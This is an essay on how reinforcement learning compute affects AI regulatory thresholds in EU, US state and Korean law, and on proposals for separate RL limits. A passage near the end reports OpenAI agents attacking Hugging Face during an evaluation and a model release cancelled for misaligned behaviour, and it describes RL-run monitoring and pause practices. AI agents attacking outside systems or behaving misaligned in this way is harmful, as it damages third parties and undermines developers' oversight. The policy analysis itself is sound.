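# Reinforcement learning's growing share of AI training compute and the regulatory thresholds built on pretraining

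## How reinforcement learning adds to training compute, and what the legal thresholds count

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Legislators in the European Union, several US states and South Korea have set compute thresholds above which a developer takes on extra duties, such as safety testing, publishing risk plans and reporting incidents. When the oldest of these rules were written, developers spent nearly all of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of existing text. They have since put a growing share into reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage in which the model practises tasks and a program or another model scores its attempts. RL can improve a model's abilities considerably with a modest amount of compute, so the thresholds may no longer track the abilities they were meant to indicate.

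### The stages of training

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Developers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive applies its AI law, list small language models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters that each processed between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens.

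Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly. But if a user asks it a question, it may well reply with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model in the same way on example conversations and worked solutions written by people or stronger models, so that it learns to answer.

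In RL, the developer sets tasks, the model attempts them, and training favours the attempts that scored well, so the model does not imitate a supplied text. Supervised fine-tuning and RL together make up most of post-training, which covers everything after pretraining. Developers use post-training to make a model refuse malicious requests, among other things, and more recently to make it reason at length before it answers. In a joint essay, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, describe this "reasoning training" as a multi-stage pipeline that combines supervised fine-tuning with RL.

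### One step of reinforcement learning

A step of RL starts with a batch of tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming exercises with tests. For each task, the current model generates several rollouts, or complete attempts from the first word of reasoning to the final answer. The model chooses each token partly by chance, so rollouts of the same problem will differ, and some may reach the right answer while others do not.

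A program then scores the rollouts by comparing each final answer with the known one or by running the tests. For tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a clear summary, the developer uses a second model to score the rollouts. This is often a reward model, trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

The training program then updates the weights. In a common method, it compares each rollout's score with the average for its task. Suppose a right rollout scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the sixteen are right. The average is 0.25, so each right rollout is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The program shifts the weights in proportion to these differences, which makes the tokens in the right rollouts more probable and the tokens in the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen succeed or all fail, every score equals the average and the task contributes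 nothing to the update, so developers look for tasks that the model solves some of the time.

The updated model must then generate new rollouts for the next batch, because attempts by the earlier version are a poor guide to what the new version does. A full run repeats this step thousands of times. Epoch AI gives a figure of 8,000 steps for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Text generation usually takes most of the chip time in such a step. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. A model writing a rollout must finish each token before it starts the next, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 10,000 passes through the network, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. The judge model also takes chip time to read and write text.

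### Operations as a unit of account

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". For most large language models, six FLOP per parameter per token of training text is a good estimate. In its guidelines, the Commission calculates that a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens uses about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

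The legal thresholds are larger. A developer could reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's main threshold, by running 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for a little over three weeks, if the chips deliver half of their peak speed, as the Commission assumes in its example.

Generation makes up a different share of RL's compute in FLOP than in chip time. By the usual convention, two of the formula's six operations go to the forward pass, which runs the text through the network, and four to the backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Generating a token needs only the forward pass, so it takes about two operations. If the developer trains once on every rollout, generation accounts for two of every eight operations, or a quarter of the FLOP, even though it takes most of the time. If the developer discards enough rollouts, generation takes the larger share of the FLOP too. With sixteen rollouts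 generated and only four used for the update, the ratio of generation to training is 32 to 24. An RL budget in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) therefore can't simply be substituted for a budget in FLOP, and a rule that counted only the update would leave out a substantial part of the compute.

Legislators had practical reasons to regulate by training compute. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it is trained, but its developer has to set aside chips in advance and so knows roughly how many operations training will take. The EU's legislators made this point in the Act, and the Commission's position is that developers should therefore estimate the total before the large pretraining run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. Developers whose estimate is below the threshold have to keep tracking their compute afterwards. The DeepMind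 and Epoch AI paper criticizes how the thresholds have aged, but accepts that auditors can check training compute after the fact and compare it across companies.

The other reason was that compute tracked ability. It rises with the size of the model and the amount of text, and for years increasing either made models better. According to the Epoch AI essay, pretraining accounted for 90 to 99% of total training compute when the AI Act was drafted. For a model at exactly 10^25 FLOP, that left between 10^23 and 10^24 for everything else. The Commission now accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so at those proportions an estimate that left out post-training would still be acceptable.

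Even so, the legislators called the number "one of the relevant approximations" for capability in the Act and asked for adjustments over time. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" in its guidelines.

### Where the legal lines stand

The EU's thresholds are the lowest and the most elaborate. Its AI Act puts documentation and copyright duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in a stricter tier for models "with systemic risk". Providers in that tier must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, includes that summer's amendments to the Act and still sets the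 threshold at 10^25. Providers can argue that a particular model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can decide to place a model there whatever its compute.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added two more compute thresholds. As an indicative criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that further trains someone else's model, called a downstream modifier, becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

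The term "reinforcement learning" does not appear in Article 51 or in the Commission's list of what to count. The basis for counting RL is *Recital 111*, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. The recital counts all computation on activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. RL fits that description because developers use it to enhance capabilities, mostly before release. The Commission also reads the recital broadly, with some exceptions, such as the training of reward models. The words "prior to deployment" leave some doubt about whether RL on a model already on sale counts, though the Commission treats any further development by the same provider as part of the same model.

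In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. According to Epoch AI, the order counted pretraining and post-training but not synthetic data. The order has been revoked (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*), but several states have since adopted the 10^26 figure.

California was the first of the three states considered here to act, and its legislators explicitly included RL. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Developers above the threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those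 with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adopts the same definition almost word for word and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an earlier version required a compute bill of more than $100 million as well as 10^26 operations, and also covered any model that a developer had distilled from a frontier model. Distillation means training one model, usually smaller, to imitate another. The amendment removed both the cost requirement and the distillation clause, which was the only part of the definition that could cover a strong model whose own training cost little. The Governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the client alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act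 for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois has followed with an act that also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the count covers the original training run and any material modifications to an earlier model. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires large developers to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party.

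South Korea's AI Basic Act and its Enforcement Decree took effect on 22 January 2026 (International Trade Administration, *South Korea AI Basic Act*). The science ministry attached safety duties to systems with a cumulative training compute of at least 10^26 FLOP (Cooley, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, 2026). Under the draft decree, a system also had to meet criteria that the authorities would publish separately (Chambers, *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*).

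| Rule | Line | Reinforcement learning in the count | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption for the stricter tier | More than 10^25 FLOP | Not named; falls under enhancement "prior to deployment" | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose model | More than 10^23 FLOP, plus language, image or video output | Not named in the list of what counts | Non-binding |
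| EU guidelines, downstream modifier | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Not named in the list of what counts | Non-binding |
| US executive order 14110 (2023) | More than 10^26 operations | Counted as post-training | Revoked |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Named | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Named | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
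| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Material modifications counted | Adopted |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 FLOP | Draft decree: all computation "used for learning" | In force since 22 January 2026 |

California and New York count RL compute toward their thresholds, and with a little interpretation the EU recital does too. But all of these rules count an operation spent on RL the same as one spent on pretraining. Researchers at DeepMind and Epoch AI think this is a flaw, because reasoning training has added far more capability per operation. They estimate that the extra training for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, probably used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o, which they assume is its base model. OpenAI has not published the figures, and the researchers call this a best guess.

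If a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 10^24 of RL, the total is 9 × 10^24, which is under the EU's 10^25 threshold. If another company downloads the pretrained weights and does the same RL itself, it has used an eighth of the original compute, well short of the one-third threshold for modifiers. Either way, the result may be as capable as a model that crossed 10^25 on pretraining alone. If the RL compute instead matched pretraining, both the developer and the modifier would exceed their thresholds, and the rules would work much as their drafters intended. Whether thresholds based on total compute, or a fraction of it, can catch the capability that RL adds therefore depends largely on how big RL runs have become and how much capability they add for the compute they use.

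## The case that thresholds on total training compute still work

People who want to keep a single threshold on total compute argue that it only needs to select the models that regulators and developers should examine closely. Tests of those models then determine whether anything needs fixing. The threshold can misclassify many models and still be useful, as long as it seldom misses a dangerous one and the tests clear the harmless ones.

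### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the fullest version of this view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They start by linking training compute to harm. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more harm, because people can misuse them for worse things and will rely on them more.

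Researchers have measured the first link closely, and their scaling laws predict how far the loss will fall as compute grows. The other two links are less predictable. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, models have done worse on a few tasks as they scaled up, and how much harm an ability does depends on who wants to use it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler acknowledge all of this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

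Defenders of compute thresholds argue that the better proxies come too late or are too hard to measure. A developer knows its training compute in advance, as the EU's legislators also noted, and a cloud provider can check the figure from chip usage without seeing the model or the data. Compute is also hard to game, because cutting it makes the model worse if the methods stay the same, whereas a company might be able to lower its score on a particular benchmark and keep the model just as capable.

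Compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts small firms. Heim and Koessler put the chip cost of 10^26 operations at about $70 million and of 10^25 at about $7 million, using a rental price they call rather optimistic and leaving out staff. This argument is much stronger for the American thresholds than for the European one. Many start-ups can raise $7 million, and the same paper cites an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years. In July 2024 Heim and Koessler identified four models above 10^25, three of them from outside estimates. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) puts the number at around 20 by the end of that year.

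Heim and Koessler conclude from these strengths and weaknesses that the cruder a measure is, the lighter and easier to reverse the duties it triggers should be. Compute is a crude measure, so crossing the threshold should require a company to notify the regulator and test the model, and perhaps to take precautions such as securing the weights against theft. The test results should then determine which further safeguards the company needs, and it should be free to drop precautions that prove unnecessary.

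Regulators in other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether the concentration of a contaminant passes a set level, and studies the site thoroughly only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, though a platform just above that number isn't necessarily more harmful than one just below it.

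### Why not test every model directly?

If capability tests make the final decision, a regulator could skip the compute threshold and define the regulated models by what they can do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an Institute for Law & AI article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale, Heim and colleagues, makes the legal case against this. It treats a threshold as a filter and a trigger for scrutiny, and argues that capability tests are too unsettled to serve as the trigger themselves.

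Supporters of compute thresholds have practical reasons for not relying on tests of a model's abilities instead. Test questions leak into training data, and small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a score. There is no agreed set of tests, so two evaluators may get results that can't be compared. Red-teaming, in which experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour, is even less standardised. It is also far easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. If a law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a company might not know whether it was covered until after it had trained the model and perhaps released it.

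In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill with a 10^26 threshold, and asked whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. A month later, *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argued that this would require expensive tests on every new model, which the largest companies could afford but start-ups could not. The growing number of models gives this argument some force. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had passed 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by mid-2024.

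Transformer also limits its case for compute thresholds to what it calls "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that no model has yet but that the next generation may have, such as substantial help with building a biological weapon. The article expects these abilities to appear first in the models trained with the most compute. A regulator would therefore set the threshold just above the current generation, test any model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if the tests find nothing alarming. The article explicitly sets aside whether thresholds should instead come down over time, as models trained with less compute catch up.

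### Counting reinforcement learning

In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 posed an obvious problem for compute thresholds because its reasoning training used little compute. An article in Transformer proposed a simple fix, which was to count the compute used for reinforcement learning as well, or even the compute a model uses when it answers. Failing that, a law could also cover models that perform as well as those above the threshold, though the article calls this "a bit of a fudge".

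If every stage of training counts toward one total, growth in any stage brings a model closer to the threshold, so heavier RL should put more models into the stricter tier without any change in the law. A developer who pretrains with 8 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 once RL uses more than 2 × 10^24, a quarter of the pretraining compute. A developer who pretrains with 5 × 10^24 crosses it when RL compute matches pretraining compute, and one who pretrains with 10^24 needs nine times as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

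Defenders can also argue that the strongest models should still come from the developers with the most compute. RL runs on the same scarce chips as pretraining, so a company with many chips can do more of both. Heim and Koessler expected post-training to make each model more capable without much changing their ranking. They thought a model with clever post-training was unlikely to overtake one pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute, and they cited evidence that some techniques work better on larger models. If every developer gets a similar boost, the models trained with more compute will still be the more capable ones.

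I find it useful to separate two things that a threshold might do here, because this argument supports only one of them. 

A threshold meant to pick out the leading models of the day only needs to rank models correctly. If it is instead meant to mark the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, a boost shared by all models is a problem, because they all reach the dangerous level with less compute than before. Heim and Koessler read the EU's AI Act as setting the first kind of threshold, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the Commission has to keep updating the threshold as the most advanced models change, which it had not done by July 2026.

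The cumulative count also helps least in the most worrying case, when RL uses little compute and so barely changes the total. If o1's extra training added less than a tenth to its training compute, as DeepMind and Epoch AI estimate, counting it would have put o1 over the threshold only if the base model was already just below it.

### What depended on post-training being small

Heim and Koessler recommended measuring only pretraining compute, which leaves out RL, and disagreed with the EU's decision to include later stages. A defender who relies on them for the cumulative rule therefore has to disagree with them on this point. They gave three reasons: scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning uses little compute, and developers fine-tune the same model so often that repeatedly re-measuring it would be impractical.

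The claim about size rested on figures from the time, when fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pretraining compute. The largest case they knew of took about 14%, apart from a small robotics model called Swift, at about 200%. Leaving out 1% makes little difference to a threshold, but leaving out a stage as large as pretraining would halve the compute counted, so this reason stops holding as RL grows.

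The worry about re-measuring applies to the thousands of small adaptations that outsiders make. It applies much less to a developer's own RL before release, which is a large run that the company plans and pays for like any other. The point about scaling laws remains a valid objection to the cumulative rule. Those laws relate pretraining compute to loss, so they give no reason to think that an operation used for RL adds as much capability as one used for pretraining, yet a single total counts the two equally.

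The administrative advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute hold up fairly well under RL. Cloud providers can record chip use whatever the workload. Companies still have to reserve chips before an RL run, although the length of the rollouts makes the total compute harder to predict. RL also costs at least as much per operation as pretraining, because the chips are idle so much of the time while they wait for memory, so small firms are no more likely to cross the threshold by accident.

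The link to risk and the resistance to gaming depend much more on post-training being small. Heim and Koessler argued that a developer can't cut compute without making the model worse. But if an operation of RL adds more capability than an operation of pretraining, a developer can replace some pretraining with a smaller amount of RL and stay below the threshold with an equally good model. Heim and Koessler distinguished deliberate evasion from general progress in algorithms, which they accepted as a reason to update the threshold occasionally, but any single company can choose to shift compute between stages.

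They did plan for post-training in another way, proposing that regulators set the threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT. Regulators could then lower it by "an order of magnitude or so" as a buffer against better techniques. The enhancements cited in the proposal were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If future techniques brought gains of that size, a tenfold buffer would cover only the lower part of the range.

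Heim and Koessler also foresaw that pretraining might come to matter less for a model's final abilities, which would make compute a worse guide. They expected any such change to be slow. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, about a month after Heim and Koessler last revised their paper.

### A later attempt to draw the line

In early 2025, Pistillo and Villalobos described how a developer could train a model to just under the threshold and then continue on general data under the name of fine-tuning. They wanted US rules to count such disguised retraining, but not all fine-tuning, because it typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining and Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

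The 15% comes from a scaling law. In the *Chinchilla* study, a 2022 paper on how to divide compute between model size and data, loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. Loss measurements vary by about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before one can be confident that it is real. Lowering loss by 2% takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times as much compute. That is a 14.4% increase, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up to 15%.

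That test is sensible for identifying more pretraining under another name, but it works badly for RL, which trains a model to succeed at tasks and need not improve its prediction of ordinary text. On the estimate for o1, its reasoning training would have fallen under 15% and not been counted. The paper itself mentions a fine-tuning method that drastically improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that the proposal was meant to repair, and California and New York have since written laws that count RL compute without any minimum.

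Pistillo and colleagues put more weight on keeping the threshold current. They suggest that legislators let agencies change it quickly and take comments afterwards, and that legislators set a date for each review, since a survey of US agencies found that a clear interval made reviews more likely. They also consider stating the threshold in "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms much as an index adjusts prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it. RL makes the calculation harder, because it would require estimating how many pretraining operations one RL operation is worth, and the answer may differ from one ability to another.

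## The case for separate limits on reinforcement learning compute

Some researchers and legislators want to keep compute as the trigger, for the practical reasons Heim and Koessler gave, but stop adding it all into one total. A small RL run that greatly improves a model barely changes that total, but it would stand out under a rule that measures RL compute separately.

A rule for RL compute could cap post-training separately, count each RL operation as several, set a fixed limit for companies that modify someone else's model, or impose duties when a large RL run begins.

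### A ceiling for post-training

The most detailed example comes from a draft treaty that goes much further than any existing law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far smarter than humans.

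The treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 FLOP and those ceilings, a developer would need advance approval. It would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute, and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to sign off. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight.

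The treaty defines post-training to include RL and supervised fine-tuning, as well as any further training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues added the lower ceiling mainly because of these older models. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. Nobody can take those weights back, but governments could still stop people from heavily modifying the models.

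Scher and colleagues did not derive the 10^23 FLOP ceiling from a measurement of what RL adds, and they call their numbers best guesses that need further study. They warn that a method that used fine-tuning operations much more efficiently would put the whole agreement at risk. The ceiling would only partly limit such a method. It would let DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that they put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP, receive post-training worth about 3% of its original compute. A technique that needs 0.1% to 1%, like the one Pistillo and Villalobos mention, would use between 3 × 10^21 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP. The upper end would need the inspectors' approval, but the lower end would not.

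The drafting also leaves two ways around the ceiling. First, the limits apply to each run, and the articles that set them have no rule for adding up successive runs. A developer could therefore propose ten runs of 9 × 10^22 on the same model, and the inspectors would have to refuse them one by one. Second, the definition of pretraining includes RL done before "any task- or domain-specific adaptation", so a developer that mixed general RL into the initial training could claim the higher allowance of 10^24.

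Few others have proposed anything similar. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten, compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four set compute thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, but only Scher and colleagues give a separate figure for post-training. Another of the eight, by Miotti and colleagues, would require a licence for any modification that increases a model's capabilities, regardless of how much compute it uses. In principle, that would cover RL that uses little compute, but someone would have to establish that the capabilities had increased.

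Low limits are also hard to enforce against anyone willing to hide their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100 chips or more, mostly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. At half their peak speed, 100 H100s would need nearly eight months to reach 10^24 FLOP but a little over three weeks to reach 10^23. RL would take longer, but a secret RL run would still be much easier to finish than a secret pretraining run. The treaty requires governments to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, but they can do this only for the clusters they find.

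### Counting an RL operation as several

A legislator who wanted to keep a single threshold could multiply RL compute by a weight before adding it to the total. The weighted total is then the pretraining compute plus the weight times the RL compute. Take a developer that uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10^23 for RL, under the EU's presumption of 10^25:

| Weight on RL | RL as counted | Weighted total | Result |
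|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^24 | Well below the threshold |
| 5 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 | Below the threshold |
| 10 | 5 × 10^24 | 10^25 | Exactly at the threshold |

The EU's presumption applies only above 10^25, so a weight of 10 leaves this model just outside it and a weight of 11 brings it in. A developer that used 8 × 10^24 for pretraining and 10^24 for RL would cross the threshold with any weight above 2. For the same training run, the legal result depends on the weight the regulator picks.

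In principle, researchers could measure the right weight. Suppose RL improves a model as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by some factor g would have. The right weight is then (g − 1) times the ratio of pretraining compute to RL compute. In the table that ratio is 10, so a weight of 5 means that RL had the same effect as increasing pretraining compute 1.5-fold, and a weight of 10 means the same effect as doubling it. Heim and Koessler cited post-training enhancements worth a 5- to 20-fold increase. If an RL run a tenth the size of pretraining produced gains that large, the weight would be between 40 and 190.

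Nobody has measured g well enough to choose a value from that range, and there may be no single correct value. RL works best where a program can check the answers, so the factor could be much larger for mathematics than for writing. A fixed weight also assumes that every RL operation adds as much as the one before. If the gains shrink as a run goes on, the weight will be too low for short runs and too high for long ones. The weight would also apply to RL that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, so safety training would count against the developer at the same inflated rate.

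No published proposal seems to give a figure for such a weight. The closest is the draft treaty's rule for operations on numbers of different lengths. Scher and colleagues count compute in operations on 16-bit numbers, so an operation on longer numbers counts as more than one, and an operation on shorter numbers still counts as one. That conversion has a physical basis, because the chip does more work to process longer numbers. A weight for RL would instead have to rest on experiments that change with every new training method.

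### A fixed limit for companies that modify a model

California's legislators tried a limit of this kind in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company that did the fine-tuning would then have had the duties of a developer, including a written safety protocol, the ability to shut the model down completely and an annual outside audit.

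Legislators added the minimum cost late. A California Assembly committee analysis from June 2024 describes a version with the same number of operations and no minimum cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in his *Guide to SB 1047* that, after the change, a company that spent less than $10 million of its own on fine-tuning, trained no $100 million model and rented out no very large cluster had almost no obligations under the bill. A state agency could have reset the number of operations starting in 2027, but only a new law could have lowered the dollar amounts.

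A fixed limit treats the same amount of compute the same way whatever the size of the base model. The bill's limit of 3 × 10^25 operations is 30% of the compute used to train a 10^26-operation model, close to the one-third test that the European Commission later chose for modifiers. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, the limit is only 3%, while the Commission's test would still allow a third.

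But the bill would have missed the low-compute RL that worries critics of a single total. An outside company that used a tenth of the original compute for reasoning training on a 10^26 model would have used 10^25 operations, a third of the limit. The fine-tuning clause did not cover RL on open-weight models below 10^26. The bill also defined fine-tuning as adjusting a model's weights by "exposing it to additional data" and did not mention RL, which left room to argue over whether rollouts the model generates are additional data.

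Spending could have been the better measure for RL if the legislators had used it differently. At the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, so a company would have passed the $10 million limit well before the limit on operations. RL would reach a spending limit after even fewer operations, since its operations tend to cost more. But the bill required both conditions, so the spending limit could exempt companies but could not cover any that were below the limit on operations. Had either condition been enough, an RL run of 10^25 operations would have qualified if each operation cost one and a half times as much as in pretraining. A spending limit, however, allows more operations as compute gets cheaper.

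SB 53, the law that California adopted a year after the veto, has no separate limit for fine-tuning and relies on a single total.

### Duties that begin with a large RL run

A regulator could also regulate the RL run itself without changing how it classifies models. A developer planning a run above some size would have to notify the regulator, or show that the run was safe, before starting or continuing it.

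OpenAI's current practice comes closest to this, although the company adopted it voluntarily. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also held back its largest planned RL run while it studied smaller ones. On 29 September it published guidelines for RL training that cover alignment, containment and monitoring.

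The guidelines are meant to lead towards safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would extend the idea from deployment to training. Quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover RL on frontier models but not deployment, and The Indian Express gives no FLOP threshold for them. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced and described a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI also acknowledged there that its requirements slow down releases.

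Where OpenAI does set a definite threshold, it bases it on capability. For models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models, it monitors all RL training and evaluation that involves tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. Generation takes most of the chip time in RL, so a law requiring the same monitoring for every large run would raise the cost of most of each run.

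A duty attached to each RL run would suit how companies now reuse base models. After OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of misaligned behaviour, it hoped to do further RL runs on the same base model, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The EU asks for an estimate of compute before the large pretraining run, but one such run can produce several generations of a model. A trigger for RL would involve the regulator again each time. It would need one rule for runs that are extended, as a developer may do when a run is going well, and another for runs split into smaller ones.

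OpenAI's more recent proposal also suggests why RL may need its own trigger. The company wants common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. It would set them mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). RL produces much of that reasoning, so a limit on perplexity could leave a model's RL almost unregulated.

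### Small developers and the boundary of RL

A limit low enough to cover cheap RL runs will also cover small developers. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000, and even if RL cost several times as much per operation, a start-up or university laboratory could afford it. Scher and colleagues can accept this because they want to stop AI progress altogether, and they set the limit for unsupervised training only high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. An ordinary regulator would want a cost threshold like SB 1047's $10 million, which would exempt the cheap runs that motivated the separate limit. Lighter duties, such as a short notification, would ease the conflict, but the regulator would have to sort through many more notifications about harmless runs.

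The objection that the numbers are arbitrary is less serious for a cap than for a weight. Governments often choose round numbers to avoid arguing about vaguer terms, and Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The treaty they propose would let its director-general change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. But unlike kilotons, which measure the explosion itself, FLOP measure only what went into a model, so a cap on RL compute can become too loose as methods improve, even if no one breaks it.

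RL compute is also difficult to define because a developer can move work between RL and supervised fine-tuning. It could train one model with a great deal of RL, have that model write out worked solutions, and fine-tune a second model on them. Under a limit on RL alone, the second model would have used no RL compute. A ceiling on all post-training, like the one in the draft treaty, would count the fine-tuning but not the RL that went into the first model. The EU's recital includes synthetic data generation, which would add the compute used to write the solutions, but that may be small compared with the compute used to train a model that could find them.

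## The case for moving away from compute per model

Weights and ceilings for RL still depend on a regulator being able to sort models by counting the operations that went into each one. Several critics argue that counting was a reasonable shortcut while every leading developer built models in roughly the same way, but stopped being one when developers found other sources of capability. Some would look at the company instead of the model, and others at what the model can do when tested.

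### What a count of one model's training leaves out

In a joint essay, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI estimate that o1 gained a lot of capability from a little reasoning training. They add that its scores would barely have changed if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining, so a plain total of training compute underrates a model like o1.

Defenders of compute thresholds would answer that regulators can lower the threshold from time to time. The writers accept that this would work if developers had only become more efficient at pretraining. It works less well when the mix of training stages is changing, because two models with the same total compute can then differ greatly in ability. How much this matters depends on whether RL stays so productive in larger runs, which the writers treat as an open question. If the returns fall, total compute becomes a fairer measure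 again.

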